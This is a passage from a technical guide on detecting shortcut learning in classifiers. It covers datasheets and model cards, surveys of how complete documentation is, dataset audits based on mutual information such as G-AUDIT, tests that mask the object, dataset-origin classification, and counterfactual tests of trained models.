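- What equipment, software or people collected the data, and over what period?
- What information is missing from individual samples, and why?
- Are there errors, noise or redundant samples?
- How are samples related to one another, and what is the reason for any recommended split into training and test data?
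- What processing did the data go through, and did anyone keep the raw version?
- Could anything about the composition or collection affect future uses?

None of these questions directly covers whether the answer differs between labels, which matters most for shortcuts. A datasheet could truthfully give a collection period of 2015 to 2020 even if all the negatives date from before 2018 and all the positives come later. A simple remedy is to answer each question separately for each label.

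Gebru and colleagues advise dataset creators to read all the datasheet questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans. They also oppose automating the datasheet, because its main purpose for creators is to make them think. Software can still record the date and device of each sample, which people do badly by hand.

Leaving documentation until later can make it impossible to answer useful questions. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapts the datasheet template for experts who describe datasets that other people made. It notes that such experts rarely know much about collection and preprocessing, the stages where many incidental cues enter the data.

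### Model cards

A model card is a one- or two-page description of a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, ask developers to state the model's version, its intended and unsuitable uses, its training and test data, and its performance under different conditions.

The "Factors" part is the most relevant to shortcuts. It covers groups of people, the instruments that captured the input, and the environment. Developers list the factors that might plausibly affect performance and the factors they tested, and explain any difference between the two lists.

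Mitchell and colleagues filled in a model card for a classifier that detects smiles in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They listed age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as factors that might be relevant, but tested only age and gender because the dataset had no labels for the rest. The card is useful because it shows which of these factors were not tested.

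Reporting performance by factor can still hide a shortcut if the card gives only accuracy. Suppose 90% of the scans from a portable machine show disease, compared with 10% from a fixed machine. A classifier that only recognises the machine is 90% accurate on both. Splitting the results by label as well shows that it wrongly flags every healthy patient on the portable machine and misses every sick patient on the fixed one. The smile detector's card gives false positive and false negative rates for each combination of age and gender, the right format for finding this kind of failure.

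An auditor also needs to know exactly which trained copy the card describes, because a result for one copy is weak evidence about a retrained one. The copies D'Amour and colleagues compared had equivalent scores but behaved differently. The model's record should include the random seed, a fingerprint of the final weights, the pretraining data, the augmentations and the rule for choosing among candidate models.

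### A list of suspected cues

An audit needs something close to the two lists of factors on a model card, plus a reason for suspecting each cue and someone to rule on it. The table below records these for an invented classifier, a phone app that labels photographs of wheat leaves as "healthy" or "rust" (a fungal disease).

| Suspected cue | Why it might follow the label | Is it legitimate? | How to test it | Who decides |
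|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory bench in the background | Researchers picked the diseased leaves and photographed them indoors, but photographed healthy ones in the field | No | Photograph the same leaves in both places and compare the scores | Plant pathologist |
| Compression by a messaging app | Farmers sent most of the rust pictures by message, while a research station uploaded the healthy ones directly | No | Compress the healthy pictures in the same way and see whether their scores rise | Lead engineer |
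| Yellowing of old leaves | Rust builds up late in the season, when healthy leaves turn yellow too | Disputed: yellowing may make rust likelier, but growers need early warnings | Compare false alarms and missed cases month by month | Plant pathologist and growers' representative |

The people who collected the data are the best source of rows, since a photographer may remember the bench even if it isn't in the datasheet. Statistical screening of the recorded attributes can add more rows.

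Each row should state who decides whether the cue is legitimate and, where possible, include the decision before anyone runs the test. Once a team learns that its accuracy depends on a cue, it has a strong motive to call the cue legitimate. A cue that the team cannot yet test should stay on the list, with the reason it cannot be tested. In the example, the team cannot make the month-by-month comparison if nobody kept the dates of the photographs.

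### How well people fill in these documents

Several surveys have measured how complete such documents are. Three cover Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined its model cards, and *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) did the same for datasets. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to extract information about models with more than 100 downloads. In medicine, Galanty and colleagues reviewed public collections of MRI scans, eye photographs and heart recordings. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined the information that manufacturers had made public about radiology software certified for sale in the EU.

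| Survey | What it covered | Information present |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 model cards, 2022 | Training 74%, limitations 17%, evaluation 15% |
| Yang and colleagues | 24,065 datasets, 2023 | Any text in a dataset card 31% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models, 2026 | Datasets 39%, technical limitations 17% |
| Galanty and colleagues | 37 medical datasets, 2019–2023 | Location 92%, device 86%, collection dates 46%, annotation instructions 26%, missing data 14% |
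| Fehr and colleagues | 14 radiology products, 2023 | Samples per class 5 products, collection period 3, scanner maker 2, scanner model 0 |

The averages for Hugging Face include many models and datasets that hardly anyone uses. Among the 100 most downloaded models, Liang and colleagues found that 39% of cards had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. Yang and colleagues found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards had every recommended section filled in, compared with only 7.9% of those with no downloads.

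Even popular dataset cards can lack detail in the useful parts. In those 100 popular cards, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up 2.1% of the text. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that only 17% of 321 sampled dataset cards had even partial content on how the dataset was created.

The 2026 survey included 1,082 image classifiers, a small share of the models it covered. Of these, 914 (84%) had a named dataset and 214 (20%) had a description of technical limitations. Naming a dataset is easy when it is a well-known public one, and the name gives little information about cues.

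Counting filled fields can also be misleading. Erfan and colleagues found a description for 99.99% of models, but only 0.22% had one that went beyond placeholder text. Their software also found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, probably because it failed to detect such statements. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 model cards, far above Liang and colleagues' 15%. However, the two samples differ, and the criteria for counting metrics as present probably do too, so the gap is not good evidence of improvement.

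Fehr and colleagues read only public documents and spent at most ten minutes on each maker's website. Regulators and hospitals may have received more information. Even so, seven of the 14 products had no public information about their training data, so an outsider could not have started a list of suspected cues from public documents.

### Recorded but not tested

Recording an attribute can reveal a shortcut only if someone compares the model's results across that attribute's values. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products. Of these studies, 392 reported the number of patients by sex, age, or race and ethnicity, but only 77 also reported the product's performance for those groups. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report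 performance by group.

The review did not count comparisons by scanner or hospital, although Walston and colleagues mention that many studies already make them. Its figures therefore cover only how often researchers test demographic attributes, which is narrower than how often they test for shortcuts.

Walston and colleagues also calculate how low a product's sensitivity (the share of cases it detects) could be for one group of patients, given its overall sensitivity. If the product detects a share S of all cases and the group makes up a share x of the patients, its sensitivity for that group could be as low as 1 − (1 − S)/x, which would happen if every missed case were in the group. One chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of patients, so its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group making up 14% of patients, it could be zero. Strictly,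 x should be the group's share of the patients who have the disease, which may differ from its share of everyone tested. The same calculation applies to patients grouped by scanner or hospital.

Some datasets are too small for the comparison even when the records exist. Walston and colleagues estimate that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets probably had too few patients to compare results for men and women reliably. A team can avoid this by planning its comparisons before collecting data.

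### Errors and privacy

A complete document can still be inaccurate. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. The surveys above mostly checked whether information was present, not whether it was true. An auditor should compare a random sample of records with the original files, scanner logs or clinic schedules. Errors that are more common for one label deserve the most attention because they can hide a cue or suggest one that doesn't exist.

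Privacy is a harder problem because people may reasonably refuse to disclose some of the attributes an auditor wants. But leaving an attribute out of the records does not remove it from the images. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex from chest X-rays, including X-rays from other hospitals. If a team deletes the column for sex, the classifier can still use sex as a shortcut, and the team can no longer check whether it does.

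When local records lack such attributes, Walston and colleagues suggest an additional test on a benchmark dataset that has them. The test can reveal a difference between groups, but the benchmark may not share the local hospital's scanners or practices. Random codes for sites and devices are enough for counting, and months can often replace exact dates. Someone still needs to keep the key to the codes under restricted access, because an auditor can't tell from the label "scanner 7" why most of that scanner's images are positive.

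## Auditing the dataset before training

Before training a classifier, a team with good records can measure the two properties that let a cue become a shortcut, which Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) call utility and detectability in *Data AUDIT*. Utility is how much an attribute, such as the scanner, reveals about the label. Detectability is how well a network can predict the attribute from the input alone.

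A team at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration later extended the method from images to text and tables. They named the new version G-AUDIT, and ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reports its publication in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate each recorded attribute's utility from the labels and the records. This needs no training.
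2. Train small networks to predict each attribute from the input, and score them on samples outside their training data. This gives the attribute's detectability.
3. Rank the attributes by both scores, and ask people who know the subject which of the high-ranking ones are legitimate.
4. Add an artificial cue to the data at several strengths and train a classifier on each version, to estimate how much performance a given utility could cost.

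### Working out utility by hand

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 skin images, half of them malignant, and two scanners produced 500 each. On the first scanner 80% of the images are malignant, and on the second 20%. The scanner's utility is its mutual information with the label:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Here A is the attribute, Y is the label and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a label that is positive with probability p, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). Before the scanner is known, p is 0.5 and H(Y) is 1 bit. Once it is known, p is either 0.8 or 0.2. Both values give 0.722 bits, so H(Y|A) is 0.722 and the utility is 0.278 bits.

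| Malignant share on the two scanners | Utility (bits) | Accuracy of guessing from the scanner alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 63% and 37% | 0.05 | 63% |
| 80% and 20% | 0.278 | 80% |
| 95% and 5% | 0.714 | 95% |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 100% |

A utility of 0.05 corresponds to a gap of 26 percentage points between the scanners, even though the number looks negligible.

Raw mutual information is also inflated for attributes with many values. Every file name in the dataset is unique, so the file name determines the label and has a utility of one full bit, although it would be useless for a new image. The same happens less obviously with patient codes. If each code covers four images and the labels are shuffled at random, the codes still have a utility of about 0.22 bits.

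The usual remedy is to subtract what chance alone would produce. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, use the adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (MI − E[MI]) / (max{H(A), H(Y)} − E[MI])

E[MI] is the average mutual information after random shuffling. It equals the full bit for the file names, so their adjusted score is zero. It is about 0.0007 for the two scanners, so their score stays at 0.278.

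This correction can give a low score to an attribute that fully determines the label. Suppose the 1,000 images came from 16 sites of equal size, eight of which supplied only malignant images and eight only benign ones. The site then determines the label completely, but dividing by H(A), which is 4 bits, lowers the adjusted score to about 0.25, below that of the two scanners. The raw figure in bits is therefore worth keeping next to the adjusted one.

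### Measuring detectability

To measure detectability, auditors divide the data into several parts, usually three in the work of Pavlak and colleagues. They train a network to predict the attribute using all but one part, apply it to the remaining part, and repeat until every sample has a prediction from a network that wasn't trained on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the predicted and true values, again adjusted for chance. Auditors first sort continuous attributes into bins, such as the five-year age bands in G-AUDIT.

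Images of the same patient or object have to stay in the same part of the data split to prevent leakage. Pavlak and colleagues used HAM10000, a dataset of 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions from two sites. They kept only one image per lesion, which left 7,387 images.

The method can find cues too faint for people to see. Pavlak and colleagues added random noise to some of the images and gradually made it weaker. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the network separated noisy images from clean ones perfectly. At 0.01 its AUC was 0.71, and a statistical test still detected the noise. At 0.001 the AUC was 0.53, close to guessing, and the test did not detect the noise.

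### When to take the label into account

A network can seem to detect an attribute that isn't in the image. Pavlak and colleagues created an "invisible artifact" by randomly tagging images without changing their pixels, with malignant images more likely to get the tag. Networks trained to predict the tag performed well above chance when its association with malignancy was reasonably strong.

They could do this by recognising malignancy. If the tag matches the label in 80% of the images, a network that diagnoses every lesion correctly will also guess the tag correctly 80% of the time. The way to rule this out is to measure detectability among malignant images and benign images separately:

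CMI(Â;A|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A,Y)

This is the conditional mutual information, where Â is the predicted attribute. Within one label, the diagnosis no longer helps to guess the tag. For the invisible artifact, every confidence interval for this measure included zero. G-AUDIT also trains separate networks for each label, so none of them can use the difference between labels.

Conditioning on the label is right when the label shapes the input, as a disease shapes the look of a lesion. When the input leads to the label, conditioning can create an association between independent features. Suppose half the patients in an intensive care unit have severe wounds, half have a severe infection, the two are independent, and either one is fatal. Among those who died, every patient without an infection had severe wounds, compared with half of those with an infection. Conditioning on death therefore creates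 0.25 bits of mutual information between wounds and infection.

In a task like predicting death from hospital records, death is what statisticians call a collider, a variable with two separate causes. For such tasks, G-AUDIT therefore measures detectability across all the samples together. Where the causal direction is unclear, an auditor can calculate detectability both ways and ask a specialist which version makes sense.

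Adding a fake attribute like the invisible artifact to any audit takes little work and shows whether the method raises false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* compares 13 methods for detecting shortcuts in the features that networks extract from chest X-rays. Two of them reported a shortcut every time on data that contained none. Those two were also among the three methods that flagged sex, race and age most consistently on real X-rays, so agreement between several detectors is weaker evidence than it seems.

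Conditioning on the label also fails in the datasets that most need an audit. The more closely a cue matches the label, the less it varies within each label, which leaves the network less to predict. Pavlak and colleagues found that detectability fell as utility rose. In the COVID-19 data that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt, the source never varies within either label, so its conditional detectability is zero, however obvious the difference between the sources is. An auditor who multiplied the two scores, or dropped every attribute with low detectability, would discard the worst cue in the dataset. A utility close to the maximum should be treated as a warning sign even when detectability is low.

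### Ranking the attributes

Pavlak and colleagues tested whether the two scores predict damage to a classifier's performance. They added artificial cues to the skin images, trained classifiers to recognise malignancy, and compared each classifier's results on two test sets. The first set paired the cue with the label as the training data did. In the second, the worst-case set, every benign image had the cue and no malignant image did. When the cue was heavy JPEG compression, the AUC on the worst-case set fell below 0.5 as the cue's utility increased, which means the classifier ranked benign lesions above malignant ones more often than not.

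The audit classed 32 of the 36 combinations of cue and association strength as visible. The four it missed all used very light compression, which had almost no effect on the classifiers (average AUC change of 0.0003).

Cues with higher utility caused larger falls in AUC. Among cues of equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more harm (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was between 0.72 and 0.80 across utility levels). It therefore makes sense to rank attributes by utility first, then by detectability among those with similar utility. These experiments give less support to comparing detectability between attributes whose utilities are far apart.

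The audit of HAM10000's real attributes ranked image source first, followed by skin type, the presence of a ruler and the presence of ink marks. Pavlak and colleagues excluded age, sex and lesion location from the ranking because these are clinically relevant, a medical judgement that could not have come from a score.

### Turning a score into a possible loss

A ranking does not show whether the top cue could lower a classifier's AUC by 0.01 or by 0.3. G-AUDIT estimates this with an artificial cue that any network can detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position. At first the watermark matches the label in every image. The auditors then reverse it in a random share of the images, adding it where it was absent and removing it where it was present. This lowers its utility, and they train a classifier on each version of the dataset. With equal numbers of malignant and benign images, reversing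 the watermark in 20% of them gives a utility of 0.278 bits, the same as in the two-scanner example, and reversing it in 37% gives 0.05 bits.

Each classifier is tested once with the watermark as it was in training and once with it reversed in every image. Plotting the difference in AUC against the watermark's utility gives a curve on which an auditor can look up any real attribute by its utility.

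G-AUDIT's developers applied the whole procedure to 25,331 images of skin lesions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year, image height and image width | About 0.05 each | 0.86 to 0.89 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |

On the calibration curve, the scores for year, height and width corresponded to a worst-case fall in AUC of nearly 0.2, which is large for attributes a dermatologist wouldn't think to ask about.

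Height and width are highly detectable even though the audit resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before the network receives it. The network must be predicting the original dimensions from other cues, perhaps the stretching and blur left by resizing or other differences between cameras. Cropping all the images to one size would therefore be a poor defence.

ICT Health describes how such differences can arise. The images in one skin cancer dataset came from two clinics that used different cameras. One clinic mainly treated high-risk patients, while the other was a general practice. One of them also regularly placed rulers in its photographs to track growth. A classifier could learn to treat image quality and rulers as signs of cancer, but neither would help it classify a photograph from somebody's phone.

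The estimated loss is only an approximate upper bound. It is pessimistic because real cues are harder to detect than a watermark and new data seldom reverses a cue completely. It may be too optimistic when several cues act together, because the curve covers one cue at a time. A different architecture could also give a different curve.

### Training with the object removed

Another audit takes less work and does not require recorded attributes. The auditors remove the object from every image, keep the labels, and train a classifier on what remains. If the classifier does better than chance on held-out images, something other than the object carries information about the label.

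The simplest version uses a small patch of background. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes earlier work by Model and Shamir, who cut a seemingly blank area out of each image in single-object recognition datasets. The patches show no part of the object, so a classifier that beats chance on them must be using a shortcut. Researchers have used the method to compare how strongly shortcuts affect different datasets.

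In medicine, the object is a lesion or an organ. Bissoto and colleagues, whose work Pavlak and colleagues discuss, removed clinically relevant parts of skin images and measured how well a model could still classify the lesions. On chest X-rays, an auditor can cover the lungs, leaving the shoulders, the borders and any printed markers. This would be a natural check on the COVID-19 data, where conditional detectability doesn't help. In radar images of vehicles, an auditor can blank out the vehicle and its shadow and train a model on the clutter, the echo from the surrounding ground. If each type of vehicle was recorded in its own field, the model could identify the type from the ground alone.

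The way the auditor removes the object can make the test unreliable. A mask that follows the edge of a lesion still shows the lesion's size and shape, which are both medical evidence. A tight rectangle around each lesion still shows its size. Covering the same area in every image, large enough to hide the biggest object, is safer, even though it also hides some of the background.

Scores also vary by chance, especially on small test sets. On 200 images with two equally common labels, guessing will usually score between 43% and 57%, so a score of 70% is evidence of a cue but 55% is not.

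If a classifier scores well on images with the object covered, the remaining pixels predict the label in this dataset. A classifier trained on whole images may still not use them, since the object may be easier to learn. The remaining pixels may also contain legitimate evidence. On an X-ray, tubes and wires may be an unwanted cue, but swelling outside the covered area could be a real sign of disease.

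A chance-level score rules out shortcuts only in the areas that remained in the picture, and only for a network of that type trained on that amount of data. Masking a lesion also hides any surgical ink drawn over it, so the test would miss the ink. A test that uses only a corner patch would miss a marker in the opposite corner.

The same idea works for data that has no visible background. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* tests whether hidden biases in the training data explain the high scores of programs that predict whether two proteins interact. The audit changes the training data or the model to target one suspected bias, retrains the model, and compares its performance with the original to confirm or reject the suspicion.

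### Guessing which dataset an image came from

Teams often build a dataset by merging several collections. In 2011, Torralba and Efros proposed a simple test of how different such collections are. In their game, "Name That Dataset", a program receives one image and must identify the dataset it came from. The program did far better than chance, even though the methods of the time relied on hand-designed features.

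Datasets have become much larger and more varied since then. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with YFCC, CC, DataComp, WIT, LAION and ImageNet. They trained a modern convolutional network on a million images from each dataset and tested it on another 10,000 from each.

| Datasets the network had to tell apart | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC, CC and DataComp | 84.7% | 33.3% |
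| YFCC, CC and ImageNet (highest of 20 sets of three) | 92.7% | 33.3% |
| CC, DataComp and LAION (lowest of 20 sets of three) | 62.8% | 33.3% |
| All six | 69.2% | 16.7% |

The task did not require a powerful network. AlexNet, a 2012 design, reached 77.8% on the first set in the table, and a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

A shared source seems to make datasets much harder to tell apart. The network's accuracy was below 80% in only four of the 20 sets of three datasets, the four that include both DataComp and LAION. Both take their images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the network probably had trouble separating two samples of much the same material.

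Liu and He also ran a control in which they drew several pretend datasets at random from a single real one. Since these had no systematic differences, the network could only memorise which dataset each image belonged to, which became impossible as the number of images grew. With the real datasets, training on more images improved accuracy on held-out images. A team can run the same control on its own data. If a classifier can tell two random halves of one collection apart on held-out images, the likely cause is duplicates or near-duplicates shared by the training and test data.

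Liu and He also trained a network on the combined images without dataset labels, froze it, and added a single linear layer to predict which dataset each image came from. Its accuracy was 78%. A network can evidently learn to represent an image's origin without being trained to do so, and a classifier built on that pretrained network can then easily use the information.

The test is now common in specialised fields. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists cases where it was applied to data for self-driving cars, licence plates and emotion recognition, and to 15 public collections of brain MRI scans. Medical images may be especially prone to the problem, since a pneumonia detector accidentally learned to recognise hospitals.

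In G-AUDIT's terms, dataset-origin classification measures the detectability of the source but not its utility. If the same proportion of images is malignant at two hospitals, the source has zero utility, and a score of 99% on this test does not by itself indicate a shortcut for malignancy. But even 65% is worrying if nearly all the malignant images come from one hospital.

A high score also doesn't show which differences the network used. It might tell Flickr photos from Wikipedia images by their subjects, or by compression and other traces of image processing. Liu and He found that what their network learned was partly useful for recognising objects, which suggests that subject matter played some role. For a medical dataset, the auditor should run the test separately within each label. Otherwise, if one hospital has more cancer patients, a network could tell the hospitals apart by recognising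 cancer, just as it guessed the invisible artifact.

### Legitimate predictors that look risky

Developers also want intended features to have high utility and high detectability, so the scores cannot separate a useful sign from a dangerous cue. An auditor who deletes everything at the top of the ranking may delete the best evidence along with the dangerous cues.

Wang and colleagues give examples from encrypted network traffic, where a classifier has to identify the app or malware that sent a message without reading its contents. Their tool, BiasSeeker, ranks the fields in each data packet by adjusted mutual information with the label. A classifier can almost certainly detect these fields, since they are part of the data. Across 19 public datasets, addresses and port numbers consistently ranked near the top. These often identify the particular machines in the experiment and would change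 on another network.

The requested server's name was another strong predictor. Wang and colleagues consider it fair evidence for identifying an app, but it is unreliable for identifying malware because attackers can change it to avoid detection.

Checking whether a feature behaves the same under different conditions can inform the decision. Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same apps on a fast, stable network and a slow, unreliable one. They measured how much each feature's distribution changed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was 2.36 for the window size, a setting that controls how much data a device will accept at once, but only 0.06 for the length of the transmitted segments. A classifier that relied on window size could easily fail when the connection got worse.

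A field's high rank is also a poor predictor of how much a classifier will rely on it. When Wang and colleagues randomised the addresses and ports, the accuracy of a pretrained network fell from 88.5% to 78.2% on one VPN dataset, but only from 98.9% to 98.1% on a dataset of encrypted apps. Removing some other suspected fields raised accuracy slightly. The classifiers could presumably use other features instead, which might be intended features or further shortcuts.

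### Attributes that nobody recorded, and attributes that interact

Utility and detectability can be calculated only for recorded attributes. If nobody noted which images contain a ruler, the ruler won't appear in the ranking, though it may show up indirectly through the clinic that used it, or in a test with the object removed. A clean result from G-AUDIT therefore applies only to the recorded attributes.

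Even with complete records, checking attributes one at a time can miss a combination that predicts the label. Suppose one hospital scans its sick patients on a portable machine and its healthy ones on a fixed machine, while a second hospital does the opposite. If all four groups of patients are the same size, the hospital and the machine each have a utility of zero, but together they determine the label. The two-bit task of LaBonte and Muthukumar has this structure, and a network can learn it, though more slowly than a single cue.

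Wang and colleagues argue that a feature must have some dependence on the label to serve as a shortcut, so shortcuts should appear at the top of the ranking. The hospital example shows that this is too optimistic, because neither attribute would make the list. Even a cue that is somewhat useful by itself may rank low and still be the easiest thing for a network to learn.

Calculating utility for pairs of attributes would catch the example. Twenty attributes give 190 pairs, which a computer can easily handle. But many combinations will have only a few samples each, as with the patient codes, so the adjustment for chance becomes essential. Triples are impractical in all but very large datasets.

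Conversely, several attributes may reflect a single cause. Year, height and width had nearly the same scores in the skin-lesion audit, and all three could depend on which clinic supplied the image. The auditor can check by recalculating the utility of image height within each clinic. If the utility drops to about zero, the clinic explains it, and the team has one cue to deal with instead of three.

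### Cost, and audits that stop halfway

Measuring detectability takes most of the computing in an audit. With ten attributes, three parts and separate networks for two labels, an audit trains 60 networks, and the calibration curve adds one or more classifiers for each level of utility. The networks are small enough for most teams to train, but the total grows quickly as attributes are added. Calculating utility requires no training, so a team can do it first for every attribute and then train networks for those with high utility. It should also include some with low utility if it suspects an interaction.

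The team does much of this work once per dataset instead of once per model. If it later wants to predict a different label from the same images, it can reuse the attribute predictions and recalculate the scores. This works only for networks trained on all the samples together. The team would have to replace networks trained separately on malignant and benign images.

Other dataset audits focus on fairness between groups of people. Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data* introduces AEquity, a tool for detecting and correcting biases in health datasets, which its developers applied to chest X-rays. A fairness audit overlaps with a shortcut audit when a classifier uses sex or ethnicity as a cue. It cannot replace a shortcut audit, because a watermark or a compression setting can mislead a classifier equally for every group.

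In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (2026), Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An planned a workflow that combined several audits of hospital records, with separate stages for unrepresentative samples, proxies for sensitive attributes, faulty or missing data, and changes over time. The proxy stage was to use mutual information, much as G-AUDIT does, but it never ran because the final thresholds were unavailable. The stage for changes over time never ran either, because the main dataset did not record the year or the hospital.

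The parts that did run gave mixed results. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An added information about missing values and gave more weight to under-represented groups, then predicted which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The gap between racial groups in the share of patients flagged fell from 0.206 to 0.124. But the AUC also fell, from 0.648 to 0.640, and the share of actual readmissions the model caught differed more between groups. On a second, synthetic dataset, the gap in the share flagged grew from 0.693 to 0.730.

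Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An are unusually candid about the stages they could not carry out. A reader who saw only the workflow diagram would have assumed that all four had run. Anyone relying on a dataset audit should ask for the scores for each attribute, the thresholds, and the date the team set those thresholds.

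## Testing a trained model for a suspected cue

An auditor has to test the trained model to find out whether it uses a cue, because a dataset audit can show only that a classifier could use it. Four kinds of test are common, and all require the auditor to already have a particular cue in mind.

| Test | What it requires | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by group | A record of the cue, and images of every combination of cue and label | Whether errors are concentrated where the cue is unusual | The groups may differ in other ways |
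| Counterfactual | A way to change the cue and nothing else | How much the prediction for one input depends on the cue | The edit may change more than the cue |
| Cue conflict | Inputs in which the cue and the intended feature indicate different labels | Which of the two the classifier follows | One of the two may be stronger or clearer |
| Matched test set | Records of several attributes, with some overlap between the labels | How well the classifier does when those attributes no longer predict the label | Unrecorded attributes may still predict it |

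Accuracy by group is usually the first test to run, because it needs no new or edited images. If some groups are empty, as in the COVID-19 X-ray data that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt, neither this test nor matching is possible. The auditor then has to change the cue artificially or find new images.

Matching is most useful when several attributes, such as age, sex and symptoms, correlate with the label. Splitting the results by all of them would leave only a few people in each group, whereas matching pools them into a single score. Cue-conflict tests suit cues that can't simply be deleted, such as texture.

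### Accuracy by group

The label and the cue together define the groups, as in the Waterbirds data. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, and 50 of the photographs have the unusual background.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background (cows on grass, camels on sand) | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 10 | 40% |
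| All | 1,000 | 951 | 95.1% |

The worst-group accuracy is 40%, but this has little effect on the average because the exceptions make up only 5% of the images. Even if the classifier got all 50 wrong, its average accuracy would be 93.1%. If half the photographs it classified in use had the unusual background, its accuracy would fall to 69%.

With 10 correct answers out of 25, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 59% (using Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples). The gap between 40% and 98% is therefore far too large to be chance. A classifier that relied on background alone would score 0%, and one that guessed would score about 50%. Because the interval includes 50%, the test can't show whether the unusual background pushes the classifier toward the wrong answer or just reduces it to guessing.

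A more precise answer requires more images from the rare groups. In this example each rare group makes up 2.5% of the photographs, so random collection is very inefficient:

| Images in the group | 95% interval if 40% are correct | Random photographs needed to get that many |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23% to 59% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 31% to 50% | 4,000 |
| 400 | 35% to 45% | 16,000 |

Photographing cows on beaches would be much cheaper. The new pictures should come from several beaches, cameras and days, or the team may introduce another cue. The team should also leave these pictures out of the ordinary average, or give them less weight, because they overrepresent the group.

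Small groups can give false reassurance as well. A classifier that gets all 25 images right could still have a true accuracy of 87%.

An auditor who checks many groups and reports the worst may mistake chance variation for a real weakness. Suppose there are 20 groups of 25 images, and the model's true accuracy is 90% on every one. About half the time, it will score 76% or lower on at least one group by chance. Before acting on a result like that, the auditor should test the model on new images from the same group.

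Even a large and repeatable gap doesn't prove that the classifier uses the background. People may photograph cows on beaches from further away, which would make the cows harder to recognise against any background. To rule this out, the auditor has to change the background while leaving the cow unchanged.

### Changing only the cue

A counterfactual test adds, removes or swaps one cue, leaves the rest of the input alone, and records how the prediction changes. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) used this method to test how surgical ink affected a melanoma classifier that was approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed 130 skin lesions with and without ink on the skin, and also cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink.

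| Version of the images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 benign lesions) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The same lesions were tested with and without ink, so differences between patients can't explain why false alarms more than tripled when ink was present. The AUC changed much less. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a cue that raised every score equally would leave it unchanged, even if many more healthy people crossed the threshold. Auditors should therefore also count errors at the threshold doctors will use.

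The cropped images gave fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It also removed surrounding skin and may have made the lesion fill more of the image. If the researchers had compared the marked images only with the cropped ones, they might have attributed 55 extra false alarms to the ink instead of 41.

The experiment also can't show how the classifier came to associate ink with melanoma. The researchers suggest that ink markings were more common on the melanomas in its training data, which would be easy to check with a record of which images had ink.

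### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, summarise a counterfactual test in a single number, the spurious score. It applies to a cue that goes with one particular class. The auditor takes inputs that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to that class, then adds the cue. The score is the share that move to the class:

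spurious score = (inputs that move to the cue's class) / (inputs without the cue that the model first assigned elsewhere)

In the skin-marking study, the classifier judged 91 lesions benign without ink, 90 of them correctly. With ink, it judged at least 42 of those 91 to be melanomas, including the one melanoma it had missed before. This gives a rough spurious score of at least 42/91, or 46%. The score would be higher if ink also changed some classifications from melanoma to benign, because the published totals show only the net change.

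Adebayo and colleagues count a model as reliant on a cue if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its scores are below 0.1 for every cue and class they tested. The skin classifier falls between the two. These cut-offs suit their purpose of creating two clearly different sets of models for an experiment, but they would make poor pass marks. A score of 0.09 could mean that a hospital's tag on an X-ray turns almost one in ten negative results positive.

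The spurious score also needs a baseline, because some inputs are so close to the decision boundary that almost any edit will change their predicted label. If pasting on a hospital tag changes the predicted label of 12% of the images, but pasting on a plain grey patch of the same size in the same place changes it for 10%, the tag itself has little effect.

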